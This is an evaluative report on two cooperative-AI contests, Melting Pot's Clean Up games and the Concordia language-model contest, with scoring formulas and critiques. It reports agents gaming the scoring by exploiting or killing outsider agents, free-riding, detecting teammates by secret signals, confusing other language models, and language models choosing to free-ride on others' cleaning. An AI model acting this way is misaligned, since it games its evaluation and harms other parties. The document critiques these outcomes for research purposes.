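Focal agents are the minority in visitor mode and the majority in resident mode, with background agents making up the rest. Visitors have to fit in with the majority's habits, while residents have to keep cooperating when a few strangers join them. Entrants did not know how many of their agents would take part in each test, so they needed agents that could do both.

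Entrants could practise on the substrates as much as they liked. In the final, their agents met background populations that the entrants had not been able to study, and the agents could not train any further. The contest therefore measured how well agents deal with unfamiliar players in an environment they already know.

### Clean Up

One of the four substrates was Clean Up, a game for seven players. Apples grow in an orchard beside a river, and a player gets one point for each apple it eats. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. The apples grow more slowly as pollution increases, and they stop growing once it passes a certain level.

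Any player can clean the river, but doing so earns nothing and means leaving the orchard. Each player therefore does better by eating while the others clean, but if nobody cleans, there will soon be no apples. Players can also zap each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 50 time steps.

The organisers published nine Clean Up scenarios for entrants to practise on. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the background agents, five groups of which appear below.

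| Scenario | Focal agents | Background agents | What the background agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, eat for 200, and repeat |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least two other players are cleaning |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | Clean if at least three other players are cleaning |

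The best behaviour differs by scenario. In scenario 1, the four focal agents have to do all the cleaning and accept that the visitors will take some apples. In scenario 2, they benefit from cleaning while the background agents eat, because someone is then always at the river.

In some scenarios, the intended solution was to live off other players' work. In scenario 0, the focal agents should not clean at all, because the background agents already do the cleaning and rarely eat, so apples go to waste unless the focal agents eat them. In scenario 7, the focal agents can stop cleaning once the five background agents have started, because those five will keep each other cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal agents can then "safely free-ride".

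The organisers built many of the background agents in two stages. They first used rewards to train an agent to perform simple tasks, such as cleaning or eating. Then they wrote a short program that switched the agent between tasks, for example making it start cleaning when two other players were cleaning. They tested each agent over 10 to 30 games and rejected those that didn't behave as planned.

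The other three substrates pose different problems:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** has eight players, who collect tokens for cooperating or defecting. When two players meet, their tokens decide what each of them earns, as in the loading dock example.
- **Allelopathic Harvest** has 16 players and three colours of berry. Berries ripen faster if most of the field is one colour, but the players disagree about which colour they like best.
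- **Territory: Rooms** has nine players, who gain by claiming walls. They can also break through walls and remove each other from the game for good.

### How the organisers defined and scored cooperation

The contest report, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), uses the foundation's definition of cooperative intelligence, which requires an agent to promote social welfare while achieving its own goals. The organisers turned this definition into three formulas.

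The first is the per-capita return, the average number of points that the focal agents earn. If players 1 to *m* are the focal agents and *R*ᵢ is the number of points that player *i* can expect in a game, then:

per-capita return = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₘ) / *m*

The second formula gives social welfare, the total for all *N* players, including the background agents:

social welfare = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ, where *n* = *N*

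The third formula defines the cooperative intelligence of a training method as its average per-capita return over a set of scenarios *S*, in which each scenario has a weight *P*(*S*):

cooperative intelligence = sum over all scenarios of *P*(*S*) × (per-capita return in *S*)

Trivedi and colleagues write the sum as an integral, but the idea is the same.

Social welfare is part of the written definition but not of the third formula. The organisers tried to make up for this by choosing scenarios in which agents could achieve their own goals while promoting social welfare. But an agent may be able to do well either by helping others or by harming them, and the formula gives it the same score in both cases.

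The following invented example shows the problem. Two teams each send three agents into a Clean Up scenario with four background agents.

| Invented figures | Apples per focal agent | Apples per background agent | Per-capita return | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 10 | 100 | 340 |
| Team B | 80 | 60 | 80 | 480 |

Team B's agents leave the group with 140 more apples, but Team A gets the higher score.

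The organisers then had to make scores from different games comparable, because a good score in one may be a poor score in another. According to AIcrowd, the website that hosted the contest, they compared each result with those of the baselines, the agents that Agapiou and colleagues had tested in 2022. The worst baseline in a scenario counted as 0 and the best as 1:

normalised score = (team's return − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

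Suppose, again with invented figures, that the worst baseline collected 20 apples per agent and the best 70. Team A would score (100 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 1.6 and Team B would score 1.2. A score above 1.0 means the team did better than the best baseline.

The organisers averaged the scenario scores within each substrate and then averaged the four substrate scores. A team could therefore make up for bad results in one game with very good results in another. If Team A scored 1.6, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.5, it would fall short of the baseline in half the games but still average 1.1. It would finish ahead of Team B, whose scores of 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 average 1.05.

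A score of 1.0 was also harder to reach in some scenarios than in others. It often represented the result of an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario, which is a demanding standard. But in a few scenarios, including scenario 1 of Clean Up, the exploiter did no better than an agent that moved at random. Agapiou and colleagues warned that other agents' scores could look artificially high in those scenarios. They had not tuned their baselines carefully, and described the results as a rough guide to what standard methods could do.

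### From 73 teams to eight

The contest ran in three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Games per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out scenarios | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, entrants could read the code of the background agents and submit new agents twice a day. In the practice phase, they could see their scores on 12 held-out scenarios but not the scenarios themselves, and could still change their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three earlier submissions, and its best result counted. A submission normally played 80 games in each of 51 scenarios, or 4,080 in total, but eight weaker ones played only 20 games per scenario.

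Luck had little effect on the ranking because there were so many games. Trivedi and colleagues found little overlap between the teams' margins of error, and the order stayed the same when they left out the best and worst quarters of the games.

The final test was more familiar than the organisers had intended. They had already used nearly a quarter of its scenarios to give teams feedback in the practice phase, and they later concluded that the held-out scenarios were probably too similar to the public ones.

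The number of people who entered is also uncertain. Trivedi and colleagues report "over 600 participants" in more than 100 teams, while the Cooperative AI Foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. A submission is a set of agents, and one team could make dozens of them. If more than 600 people had entered in 117 teams, the average team would have had over five members, but the contest originally allowed no more than five. The figure of 600 may include everyone who registered on the website, or someone may have mistaken submissions for participants. The number of teams that submitted agents in the first phase, 73, is a better measure of serious interest.

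### Why hand-written rules won

The winning team, Marlshmallows, did not train its agents. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game. In Clean Up, the rules work roughly like this:

1. All the focal agents walk to the west wall and stand side by side.
2. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners. The others in the line only eat apples for the rest of the game. Any focal agent that has not reached the wall also becomes a cleaner.
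3. A cleaner goes to eat when it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or when it has recently seen enough other players in the water. One of the first two cleaners leaves only after seeing three others, and the rest leave after seeing two.
4. A cleaner returns to the river when it has seen no apples for three steps.

The line at the wall shows the agents who is on their team. The third rule lets them leave the cleaning to the background agents once enough of those have joined in. Some of the public background agents start cleaning when they see two or three others doing so, and entrants could read their code. The winners may well have chosen their numbers with those agents in mind.

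The four games have rules simple enough for a person to understand, so a programmer could watch a game, find a mistake and correct it the same day. Trivedi and colleagues consider this the main reason for the winners' success, and think that trained agents might have done better in more complicated games. The background agents were also easy to predict, because many followed short scripts of their own.

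Agents that learn by reward had a harder start in Clean Up, because an agent that has not yet learned to clean may never see an apple grow, and so gets no reward that could teach it to clean. Agapiou and colleagues had found that only agents trained on the group's average reward did significantly better than random in this game. Several contest teams had to invent extra rewards. MeltingTeam, for example, rewarded its agents for removing pollution, but less than for eating an apple, so that they would not treat cleaning as the goal.

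Trained agents also had trouble telling teammates from strangers, because players see the game as a small image that does not show who belongs to which population. A programmer can solve this with a secret signal. In Territory: Rooms, each of the winners' agents begins by turning and firing its beam in a fixed order, and treats any neighbour that does not do the same as an outsider.

A team called rookie planned for its agents to turn blue in Allelopathic Harvest so that they could recognise each other, but it had confused the codes for red and blue. The team found the mistake on the last day and did badly in that game.

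### Good for the team, bad for the strangers

The organisers compared the returns of focal and background agents in the top 12 teams' games. Teams whose focal agents did very well often left the background agents with low returns. This problem was worse among teams that used hand-written rules than among teams that trained their agents.

A video from a Territory: Rooms scenario shows how this could happen. Two focal agents and one background agent start near each other. The focal agents work together to kill the background agent, then share the territory peacefully. This is a success under the contest's formula, since the two survivors have more walls to claim and the background agent's points don't count.

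Background agents can have low returns without being harmed. In scenario 0 of Clean Up, they clean for much of the game and rarely eat, so they would earn little whoever joined them. A fair test of harm would compare the points they earn alongside different teams' agents. The killing in Territory: Rooms is a much clearer case of harm, because it left the outsider unable to earn anything.

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between the two populations, and they had not considered hand-written agents. I think the scoring was more at fault than the use of hand-written rules. MeltingTeam, which trained its agents, wrote that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone only because it could not get them to tell the two groups apart.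 More capable learning agents might have found the same strategy as the programmers.

Leibo and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that researchers also measure the background agents' returns, because harm to those agents might indicate how trained agents would affect people. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the suggestion in 2022, and several of the researchers who wrote the two papers helped to organise the contest.

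The focal agents' return was the main measure because Melting Pot includes games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games the total return for all players is always zero, so it doesn't measure how well anyone played. But none of the contest's four games was of this kind, so the organisers could have included the total in the ranking.

The total alone would not have been enough, since agents that gave up all their apples could also achieve a high total. The foundation's definition also requires agents to achieve their own goals. The contest could have ranked teams by their own returns but excluded any team whose agents left the background population worse off than the baselines did.

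Leibo and colleagues also proposed testing what happens if everyone behaves in the same way, by filling every place in a game with copies of a single agent. This test would probably not have caught the problem, because nine copies of the winners' agent in Territory: Rooms would recognise each other's signal and have no outsider to attack.

### What the organisers would change

Trivedi and colleagues would now run the contest differently in three ways. They would use several measures of social welfare, including the effect on the background agents. They would rank teams on each game separately, because the top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. They would also make the final scenarios more varied, so that entrants could not prepare for them so closely.

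The organisers still called the contest a success. Eight teams had beaten the earlier results, some with trained agents, and the contest had revealed weaknesses in the test that the organisers could correct. They planned to apply the lessons to a successor contest for language model agents the following year. Their claim that Melting Pot "measures cooperative intelligence" is harder to defend, because the final scores measured how well a team's agents did for themselves among unfamiliar agents, and cooperation was only one way to do well.

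### Inferring abilities from scores

A single score also does not show why an agent succeeded. The organisers therefore used measurement layouts, a statistical method that estimates an agent's separate abilities from its results on tasks with different demands. For example, an agent that does well in most scenarios but badly whenever it has to return favours probably lacks reciprocity.

The organisers labelled each of the 51 scenarios by what it demanded, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. They published a first analysis of eight submissions in the contest report. The analysis predicted scores with roughly half the error of assuming that each submission would always get its average score. A standard machine learning model halved the error again but could not describe the agents' abilities.

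*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller study. All five researchers had also worked on the contest report, so the criticism comes from people who knew the contest first-hand.

They began with 16 labels and removed three that duplicated others. They also dropped six because agents did not score lower when those demands were present. The remaining seven were reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, dealing with newcomers and being a visitor.

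For each submission, the model estimates seven abilities and a "base chance", all between 0 and 1. To predict a score, it multiplies seven numbers, one for each possible demand. Each number is the matching ability if the scenario makes that demand, and the base chance otherwise. Because the model multiplies the numbers, a strong ability can't fully make up for a weak one.

The method is Bayesian. The model starts by treating every value of an ability as equally likely, but assumes that the base chance is probably high. It then gives more weight to the values that best explain the actual scores. The researchers fitted the model to 80% of the results and tested its predictions on the rest.

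The next table applies the study's estimates to the winners' best submission and one from a lower-placed team. The first two rows come from the study, and the predictions are calculated from its formula. Scores here run from 0 to 1 and are not on the contest's scale.

| | Winners | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.590 |
| Predicted score with none of the seven demands | 0.837⁷ = 0.29 | 0.803⁷ = 0.22 |
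| Predicted score if only reciprocity is needed | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 = 0.14 | 0.803⁶ × 0.590 = 0.16 |

The winners have a clear advantage when a scenario makes none of the demands, but lose it when the scenario requires reciprocity. The small difference between the two base chances matters because the model can use the base chance up to seven times.

Tešić and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. High-scoring submissions had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. Submissions differed little in teaching, forgiveness and coping with time pressure. The researchers concluded that the leading teams, including the winners and several teams with trained agents, probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

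The conclusion is plausible and fits what the organisers saw in the videos, but the evidence has three weaknesses. First, the base chance does not represent a complete absence of cooperation, because it also covers scenarios with any of the six demands that the researchers dropped, some of which may require cooperation too.

Second, the model does not account for which game the agents were playing. The winners did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where many of the background agents return favours and punish defection. The winners' low estimate for reciprocity may partly reflect their poor results in that one game. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some demands appeared in too few scenarios for reliable estimates.

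The third and most serious weakness is that the model infers "prosocial" abilities from the focal agents' points alone, a limitation it shares with the contest. The winners' best submission has an estimate of 0.97 for being a visitor, far above that of any other team in the top eight. This could mean that its agents fit in well with strangers or that they were good at exploiting them. Only the background agents' returns could show which.

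For future contests, Tešić and colleagues recommend clearer labels that don't overlap and more scenarios for each demand. They also suggest adding each game's effect to the model.

### Melting Pot since the contest

Most entrants in the 2023 contest trained small neural networks from scratch or wrote rules by hand. Researchers today often test language models that have already learned a great deal about cooperation during training, but they still use Melting Pot's games, especially Clean Up.

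Some papers still study agents trained by reward. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used five Melting Pot games for training and a sixth for testing. This is a harder test of adaptation than the contest, in which agents always knew the game. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) used Clean Up to examine how a concern for fairness affects agents with different degrees of altruism.

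*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used three of the games to test whether a single trained system could play many characters with recognisably different behaviour. In Clean Up, a program given only a character's behaviour correctly identified the character from ten options 69% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The hand-written rules that succeeded in the contest resemble the programs in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the code that controls players in a version of Clean Up and another apple-collecting game. A language model can write and revise such rules much faster than the contest's programmers could. In a contest with the same scoring, it could presumably also find ways for its players to recognise teammates and exploit outsiders.

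*OpenSocialJax* (2026) provides the most direct update on the contest's central question. It tested current language models over a series of trials in a more open-ended version of Clean Up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and earning high returns. Four other models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6, cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result.

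The models' notes help explain the decline. After a successful trial, some agents decided to harvest and rely on others to clean. They could see only their own apples, so they may not have realised how much their harvest depended on the group's cleaning. None of the models fully solved the problem.

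## The 2024 Concordia contest for language model agents

In the autumn of 2024, the foundation and Google DeepMind held a second contest at NeurIPS, for agents built on language models. These agents talked, bargained and made promises in English instead of moving around a grid. Their average score was below the midpoint between the worst and best possible scores, and only five agents did clearly better than a ready-made agent the organisers supplied.

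The organisers of *The Concordia Contest* at NeurIPS expected many people to use personal language model agents soon, which would make it very important that those agents cooperate well with people and with each other. The prizes again totalled $10,000.

### A language model as game master

The contest used Concordia, a free software library that Google DeepMind built for simulating groups of people. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia's design, which is borrowed from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In those games, players say what their characters try to do, and a storyteller called the game master decides what happens. In Concordia, language models act as both the players and the game master.

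A turn works roughly like this:

1. The game master tells each agent what its character can see.
2. Each agent writes, in ordinary English, what its character will try to do.
3. The game master decides what happens, including when two characters try to do incompatible things.
4. The game master records the outcome and updates any quantities that the designer wants to track. If money is one of them, it can stop a character from spending more than it has.

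An agent in Melting Pot chose from a short list of moves, but a Concordia agent can try anything it can describe, such as spreading a rumour or proposing a contract. The drawback is that the results depend on a language model's judgement. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the contest report by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), states that a language model also turned the game master's account of events into points. If that model misread what had happened, an agent could lose points even if it had cooperated well.

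### One model for every team

Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2. This is a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and it was small even for 2024. Entrants wrote only the code around it, known as scaffolding. Smith and colleagues describe an agent with a formula that amounts to this:

action = LLM(*f*(observation))

Here *f* is the entrant's code, which turns the agent's observations into the model's prompt. The simplest version would pass on the game master's description unchanged. A more elaborate one might look up earlier promises in the agent's memory, prompt the model to infer what each other character wants, calculate the money at stake with ordinary arithmetic, and then prompt the model to choose an action.

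The organisers compared several models, including Llama and Mistral, and chose Gemma 2 because it performed best for its price. Because every agent used the same model, a rich team could not win by paying for a better one, and any difference between two agents had to come from their design. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model in each step, which kept down the cost of testing.

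Using the same model, Gemma 2, for every team made the comparison fair, but the scores measure what scaffolding could get out of one weak model. A good plan could fail because Gemma 2 did not follow it. Entrants reported that their agents often said one thing and then did another.

### Five situations and a strike

The contest had five substrates, each a social situation that the organisers could move to different times and places.

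| Substrate | Situation | What makes cooperation hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Promises made while talking may not last |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub for the evening | They prefer different pubs, and some may be closed |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over fruit | Each wants a better price, but no deal helps nobody |
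| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike after a wage cut | A striker loses pay, while everyone gains if the strike succeeds |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each elder also has to satisfy people at home |

The strike scenario shows why talking matters. Smith and colleagues don't give its payoffs, so this example uses invented figures. Five workers have had their daily wage cut from $40 to $20. Each decides whether to strike today, and those who strike earn nothing for the day. If at least three strike, the boss restores the old wage for the next three days. Otherwise the wage stays at $20.

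| Pay over the four days (invented) | 0 or 1 others strike | 2 others strike | 3 or 4 others strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This worker strikes** | $60 | $120 | $120 |
| **This worker goes to work** | $80 | $80 | $140 |

At the loading dock, padding was the better choice whatever the other agent did. Here the best choice depends on how many others strike. Joining the strike brings in an extra $40 if exactly two others do, and costs $20 otherwise.

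An agent therefore needs to find out what its co-workers intend, and it can gain by changing their minds. If nobody strikes, it earns $80. If it persuades two others to strike with it, it earns $120. But if it promises to strike and then goes to work, it earns $140, as long as three others strike as promised. The substrate runs over several days, so the workers can remember who broke a promise and pressure that person next time.

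### The veil of ignorance

The organisers borrowed the phrase "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. Entrants had to design an agent without knowing which character it would play, where the story would take place or how the other players would behave. Each copy of the agent received its own memories, personality and social position, so an agent designed around one character would have been little use.

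The 2024 contest was designed partly to fix a weakness of the 2023 contest, whose winners had written separate rules for each game. In Concordia, an agent first had to infer from a description what kind of situation it was in and what cooperating would mean there.

As in 2023, the submitted agents formed the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The organisers based the other players on common kinds of human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and a willingness to cooperate only if others do. They also added groups that offered no real chance of cooperation, to test whether an agent could avoid being exploited.

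Entrants could prepare for the final scenarios, which used the same five situations as the practice ones but changed the time, the place and the number of players. They could read the practice code and submit an agent once a day for a score. They had less time to practise some situations than others. State Formation joined the public code on 19 October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), about five weeks after practice began and four weeks before it ended.

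### Elo ratings and the final

Pay in a strike and prices in a fruit market are not on the same scale, and the settings of each game also varied at random. The organisers therefore ranked the agents mainly by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. An agent's rating rises when it does better than another agent and falls when it does worse, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. On the standard scale, the expected share of wins for agent A against agent B is:

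expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

In the first stage, the organisers rated the 25 final submissions and a baseline called the rational agent. The top five then went into a final with the baseline, where they interacted with each other as well as with the organisers' players, a format known as cross-play.

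| Agent | Main idea | First-stage Elo | Final Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Look for common ground without forgetting its own profit | 1564 (4th) | 1561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Model the situation and the other players, then ask for a trusted adviser's view | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | Give each action a score for possible losses and choose the lowest | 1562 (5th) | 1533 |
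| super_agent | Consider each player's state of mind and avoid risk | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 |
| rational_agent | Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 |
| Megamind | Choose an "expert" personality to counter the other players | 1588 (1st) | 1433 |

Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won. Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel came second and Hyeonggeun Yun third. All three had entered alone.

Megamind fell from first place to last, behind the baseline. Its makers had built it to find the best personality for countering its opponents, which may have worked better against the organisers' players than against other strong entries. The evidence that it did so badly is mixed, however. The organisers also ranked the finalists with three voting methods, including Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. All three put Megamind fourth and the baseline last.

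Cha's victory is more secure, because the Elo ratings and all three voting methods put the top three finalists in the same order. But a different method in the first stage could have kept Cha out of the final, since one voting method, Ranked Pairs, placed Cha eighth in that stage. Smith and colleagues write that the top three were the strongest under every method, which is true of the final but not of the first stage.

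The differences were also small. Cha's lead of 23 points over Kulandaivel corresponds to winning about 53% of the time.

### Whether the score measured cooperation

The report sets out an ideal measure of cooperation, based on the share of players who end up cooperating. In the contest, the organisers scored each agent by its own returns, as they had in 2023. They argued that they had chosen situations in which an agent could do well only by cooperating.

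The organisers rescaled the results much as they had in 2023, but 0 and 1 now stood for the lowest and highest returns possible in a scenario instead of the worst and best baselines. In the strike example, which uses invented figures, those returns are $60 and $140. A striker in a successful strike scores (120 − 60) / (140 − 60) = 0.75, while a worker who lets three others strike scores 1.0. If the contest's payoffs were similar, the highest score went to a free-rider, and an agent that always cooperated could never reach it.

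Some entrants tried to exploit others. One team described an agent that repeated its opponents' statements with small changes to confuse the language models behind them. Two other agents, Sherlock and Secret AIgent, tried to recognise copies of themselves, much as the winners in 2023 had recognised their teammates, but Sherlock finished 23rd of 26 in the first stage and Secret AIgent 20th. The winner instead looked for common ground. The result was closer to what the organisers wanted than in 2023, although they did not publish a comparison of how the other players fared alongside each team's agents.

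### An average of 0.426

The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submissions during practice and the final. The average agent scored 0.426 across all test scenarios, with a standard error of 0.005. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most.

A score of 0.426 means that agents' returns were on average 43% of the way from the theoretical minimum to the maximum, not that the agents cooperated 43% of the time. Nobody knows how high an excellent player could have scored with the same companions.

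Before the contest, the organisers labelled each situation with the skills it seemed to need. Smith and colleagues then estimated how each label affected scores. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Discouraging antisocial behaviour is a form of norm enforcement, for example confronting a worker who has broken a promise to strike.

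The report treats this pattern as a sign that the test measures cooperation, because agents did worse in situations that required more cooperative skill. The organisers strengthened that argument by choosing the labels in advance, so they could not fit them to the results. But there were only five situations, and several labels nearly coincide with particular ones. Coordination is listed only for Pub Coordination, and persuasion for everything except Haggling, so it is hard to tell whether agents were bad at coordinating or something else made the pub game difficult.

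The measurement layouts from the first contest, which estimate separate abilities from scores, suggested that the best agents' main advantage over the baseline was persuasion. For some agents, however, the layouts' predictions were less accurate than always predicting the agent's average score.

In one exchange from Haggling, an agent playing a merchant called Maeve Parsnipvale said that it had paid two coins for each apple and offered to sell them for one and a half. When the buyer suggested one coin, the agent lowered its price to one and a quarter. It was either bluffing about its cost or offering to sell at a loss. The organisers used a language model to summarise the agents' behaviour, and the summary described this agent as patient and adaptable, with cooperative intent. Such summaries are quick to produce, but they can misclassify concessions as cooperation.

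### Fifteen successes or five

The Cooperative AI Foundation states in *Concordia Contest* that 15 submissions did better than its highest baseline. Smith and colleagues found that only five agents did significantly better than the rational agent, and that most did about as well or significantly worse.

The foundation's figure of 15 and the report's figure of five can both be true. The foundation's figure almost certainly counts the agents that ranked above the baseline, the rational agent, which came 16th in the first-stage Elo ranking. The report's figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for chance and the difficulty of each scenario. The other ten agents were ahead of the baseline, but by too little to rule out luck.

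Five is a better measure of success than the number of agents that ranked above the baseline. If all 26 agents had been equally good, the baseline would have finished 16th or lower 42% of the time by chance. That number also depends on the ranking method, and is between 13 and 15 under the report's four alternatives.

In its 2024 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation reports 878 submissions, "out of which 15" beat the best baseline. The organisers compared the baselines with the 25 final agents, so the share that succeeded was 60%, not the fewer than 2% that the wording suggests. The wording makes the contest look much harder than it was, but the figure of 15 also makes the agents look better than the statistical analysis does.

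### Limits of the test

The final used 14 held-out scenarios, compared with 51 in 2023. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that 14 text-based scenarios cover only a small part of the situations in which agents may have to cooperate.

They also report signs that agents had overfitted, or adapted too closely to the practice material. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in practice than in the final. The low average may therefore partly reflect how entrants prepared, not only how well a language model could cooperate.

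Gemma 2 sometimes produced text unrelated to the game, and agents lost track of their goals. The organisers say Gemma 2 is the only model needed to reproduce the experiments, so the game master probably ran on it too. If so, the same weak model controlled the characters and determined what happened to them.

The software also kept changing. Entrants complained about errors in the tutorials and mid-contest changes to the evaluation model, which made their earlier scores unreliable. The organisers released the version used for the final on 25 November, six days after the entry deadline, and its changes included improvements to some baseline agents.

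### Stronger models since 2024

Gemma 2 is now far behind the leading models, so the figure of 0.426 is weak evidence of what current agents can do. The organisers published the contest's code and the entrants' agents, so researchers could run the same scenarios with a newer model, though nobody appears to have published such a test.

Other experiments suggest that stronger models would fix some of the failures, but perhaps not all. A current model would rarely write nonsense or forget that it was selling apples, but it might still not cooperate.

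*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models in well-known economic games. In games where good play mostly requires sound reasoning, such as sealed-bid auctions, the models played close to the strategies recommended in theory. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four leading Anthropic models had rates between 69% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models at the time were between 1.5% and 6.3%.

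Size may explain part of that gap, which is between large and small models. But the clustering by company suggests that training choices matter too, and capable models also differed widely in the more recent Clean Up tests. If teams could choose their own model in a new Concordia contest, that choice might affect the result more than anything they wrote around it. This supports the organisers' decision to use one model for everyone, but it also means the contest left out a potentially large source of variation.

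Researchers have since built other tests for language model agents in mixed-motive settings, including *M3-BENCH* (2026) and *CoopEval* (2026). *CoopEval* also examines mechanisms that could sustain cooperation. These tests use different games from the contest, so their results can't show whether agents have improved on its average of 0.426.

### Building a community

The foundation's main goal was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, and its second was to find out which designs cooperate best. For the main goal, the number of participants matters more than their scores, and what they did afterwards matters most.

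Recruitment began with a hackathon on 6–8 September 2024, which the foundation ran with Apart Research, an organisation that holds short research events on AI safety. Participants learned to build Concordia agents and competed for a share of $2,000, according to CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024). The foundation reports that some contest teams met at the hackathon and others in its online chat group. The organisers also provided a notebook for building an agent with little or no code.

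The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* offered $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants to people from underrepresented groups or with few resources. Contestants eventually received $33,000 in computing support, with help from Google DeepMind. This seems not to have been enough, since 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey after the contest said a lack of computing power had held them back.

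The contest was cheap. Contest and hackathon prizes, computing support and travel grants came to at most $55,000, or about $280 per participant, not counting staff time and the cost of running the tests. A place at the foundation's retreat or summer school costs up to ten times as much per person. But several days with people who work in a field may do more to draw someone into it than a few evenings of programming at home.

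The organisers invited the best entrants to help write the report. The version that Smith and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 lists 68 participants as co-authors, about a third of everyone who took part. A paper at a leading conference is probably worth more to a student than a share of the prize money, and it gave participants a reason to stay involved for months after the contest ended.

The co-authors also came from places that the foundation's published grants had not reached. They include teams from Beijing, researchers at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, and staff of Bancolombia, a Colombian bank. At least three of the 68 co-authors have taken part in the foundation's fellowships or summer school.

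The contest still favoured programmers. In the survey, teams that rated their coding skills highly tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.81 between skill and final rank (1st being best). The correlation for knowledge of game theory was +0.20, which is no evidence of a link with so few teams. An economist could have entered using the notebook, but knowing economics does not seem to have been much of an advantage.

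The organisers asked entrants how they had tested, debugged and improved their agents. The published survey results do not show how many entrants were new to cooperative AI or planned to continue with it, although those figures would have been the most useful for judging whether the contest met its primary goal.

At NeurIPS that December, the organisers announced the winners and held a panel discussion on cooperation, game theory and evaluation. Of the four speakers listed in NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion with Diyi Yang, Fei Fang, José Hernández-Orallo and Joel Leibo* (2024), Yang and Fang had not helped run or advise the contest.

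### Concordia after the contest

Google DeepMind released Concordia 2.0 on 4 July 2025. It lets designers build the game master from interchangeable parts, just as they build the players. One part might hold an agent's memory and another its way of planning. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* that if an agent keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can replace only the planning part and see whether the agent improves. The contest had ranked whole agents, which made it hard to tell which part of a design had helped.

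Vezhnevets and Matyas's team expects three kinds of users: people who want to compare AI systems, generate stories, or model society. They give the contest as an example of the first use. Much of the later work serves the other two. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) shows that a March 2026 version of Concordia added tools for simulating social media, where agents can post at any time and share images. In *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), researchers at the United Nations University announced the release of a web application for building Concordia simulations without writing code.

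The library has been DeepMind's project since before the contest. The contest contributed a set of public situations for testing cooperation and the code to run and rate agents in them. The organisers added much of this in the months before the competition and during it.

No third contest seems to have followed. The foundation announced the new version of the library in August 2025, in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*. It called the 2024 contest a success but did not mention another. The workshops at NeurIPS had also stopped after two years. The foundation has not given a reason, though it wrote that running a contest on software that was still changing had posed "significant logistical and technical challenges".

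## What research the money and programmes produced

The foundation's grantees and fellows have published at several leading AI conferences, but not all of their papers are results of its spending. Cooperative AI is a small field, and many of its researchers have at some point taken the foundation's money, spoken at its events or advised it. Three grades separate the strong connections from the weak ones:

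- **Funded:** the researchers thank the foundation for money in the paper, or the foundation paid for or published the work itself.
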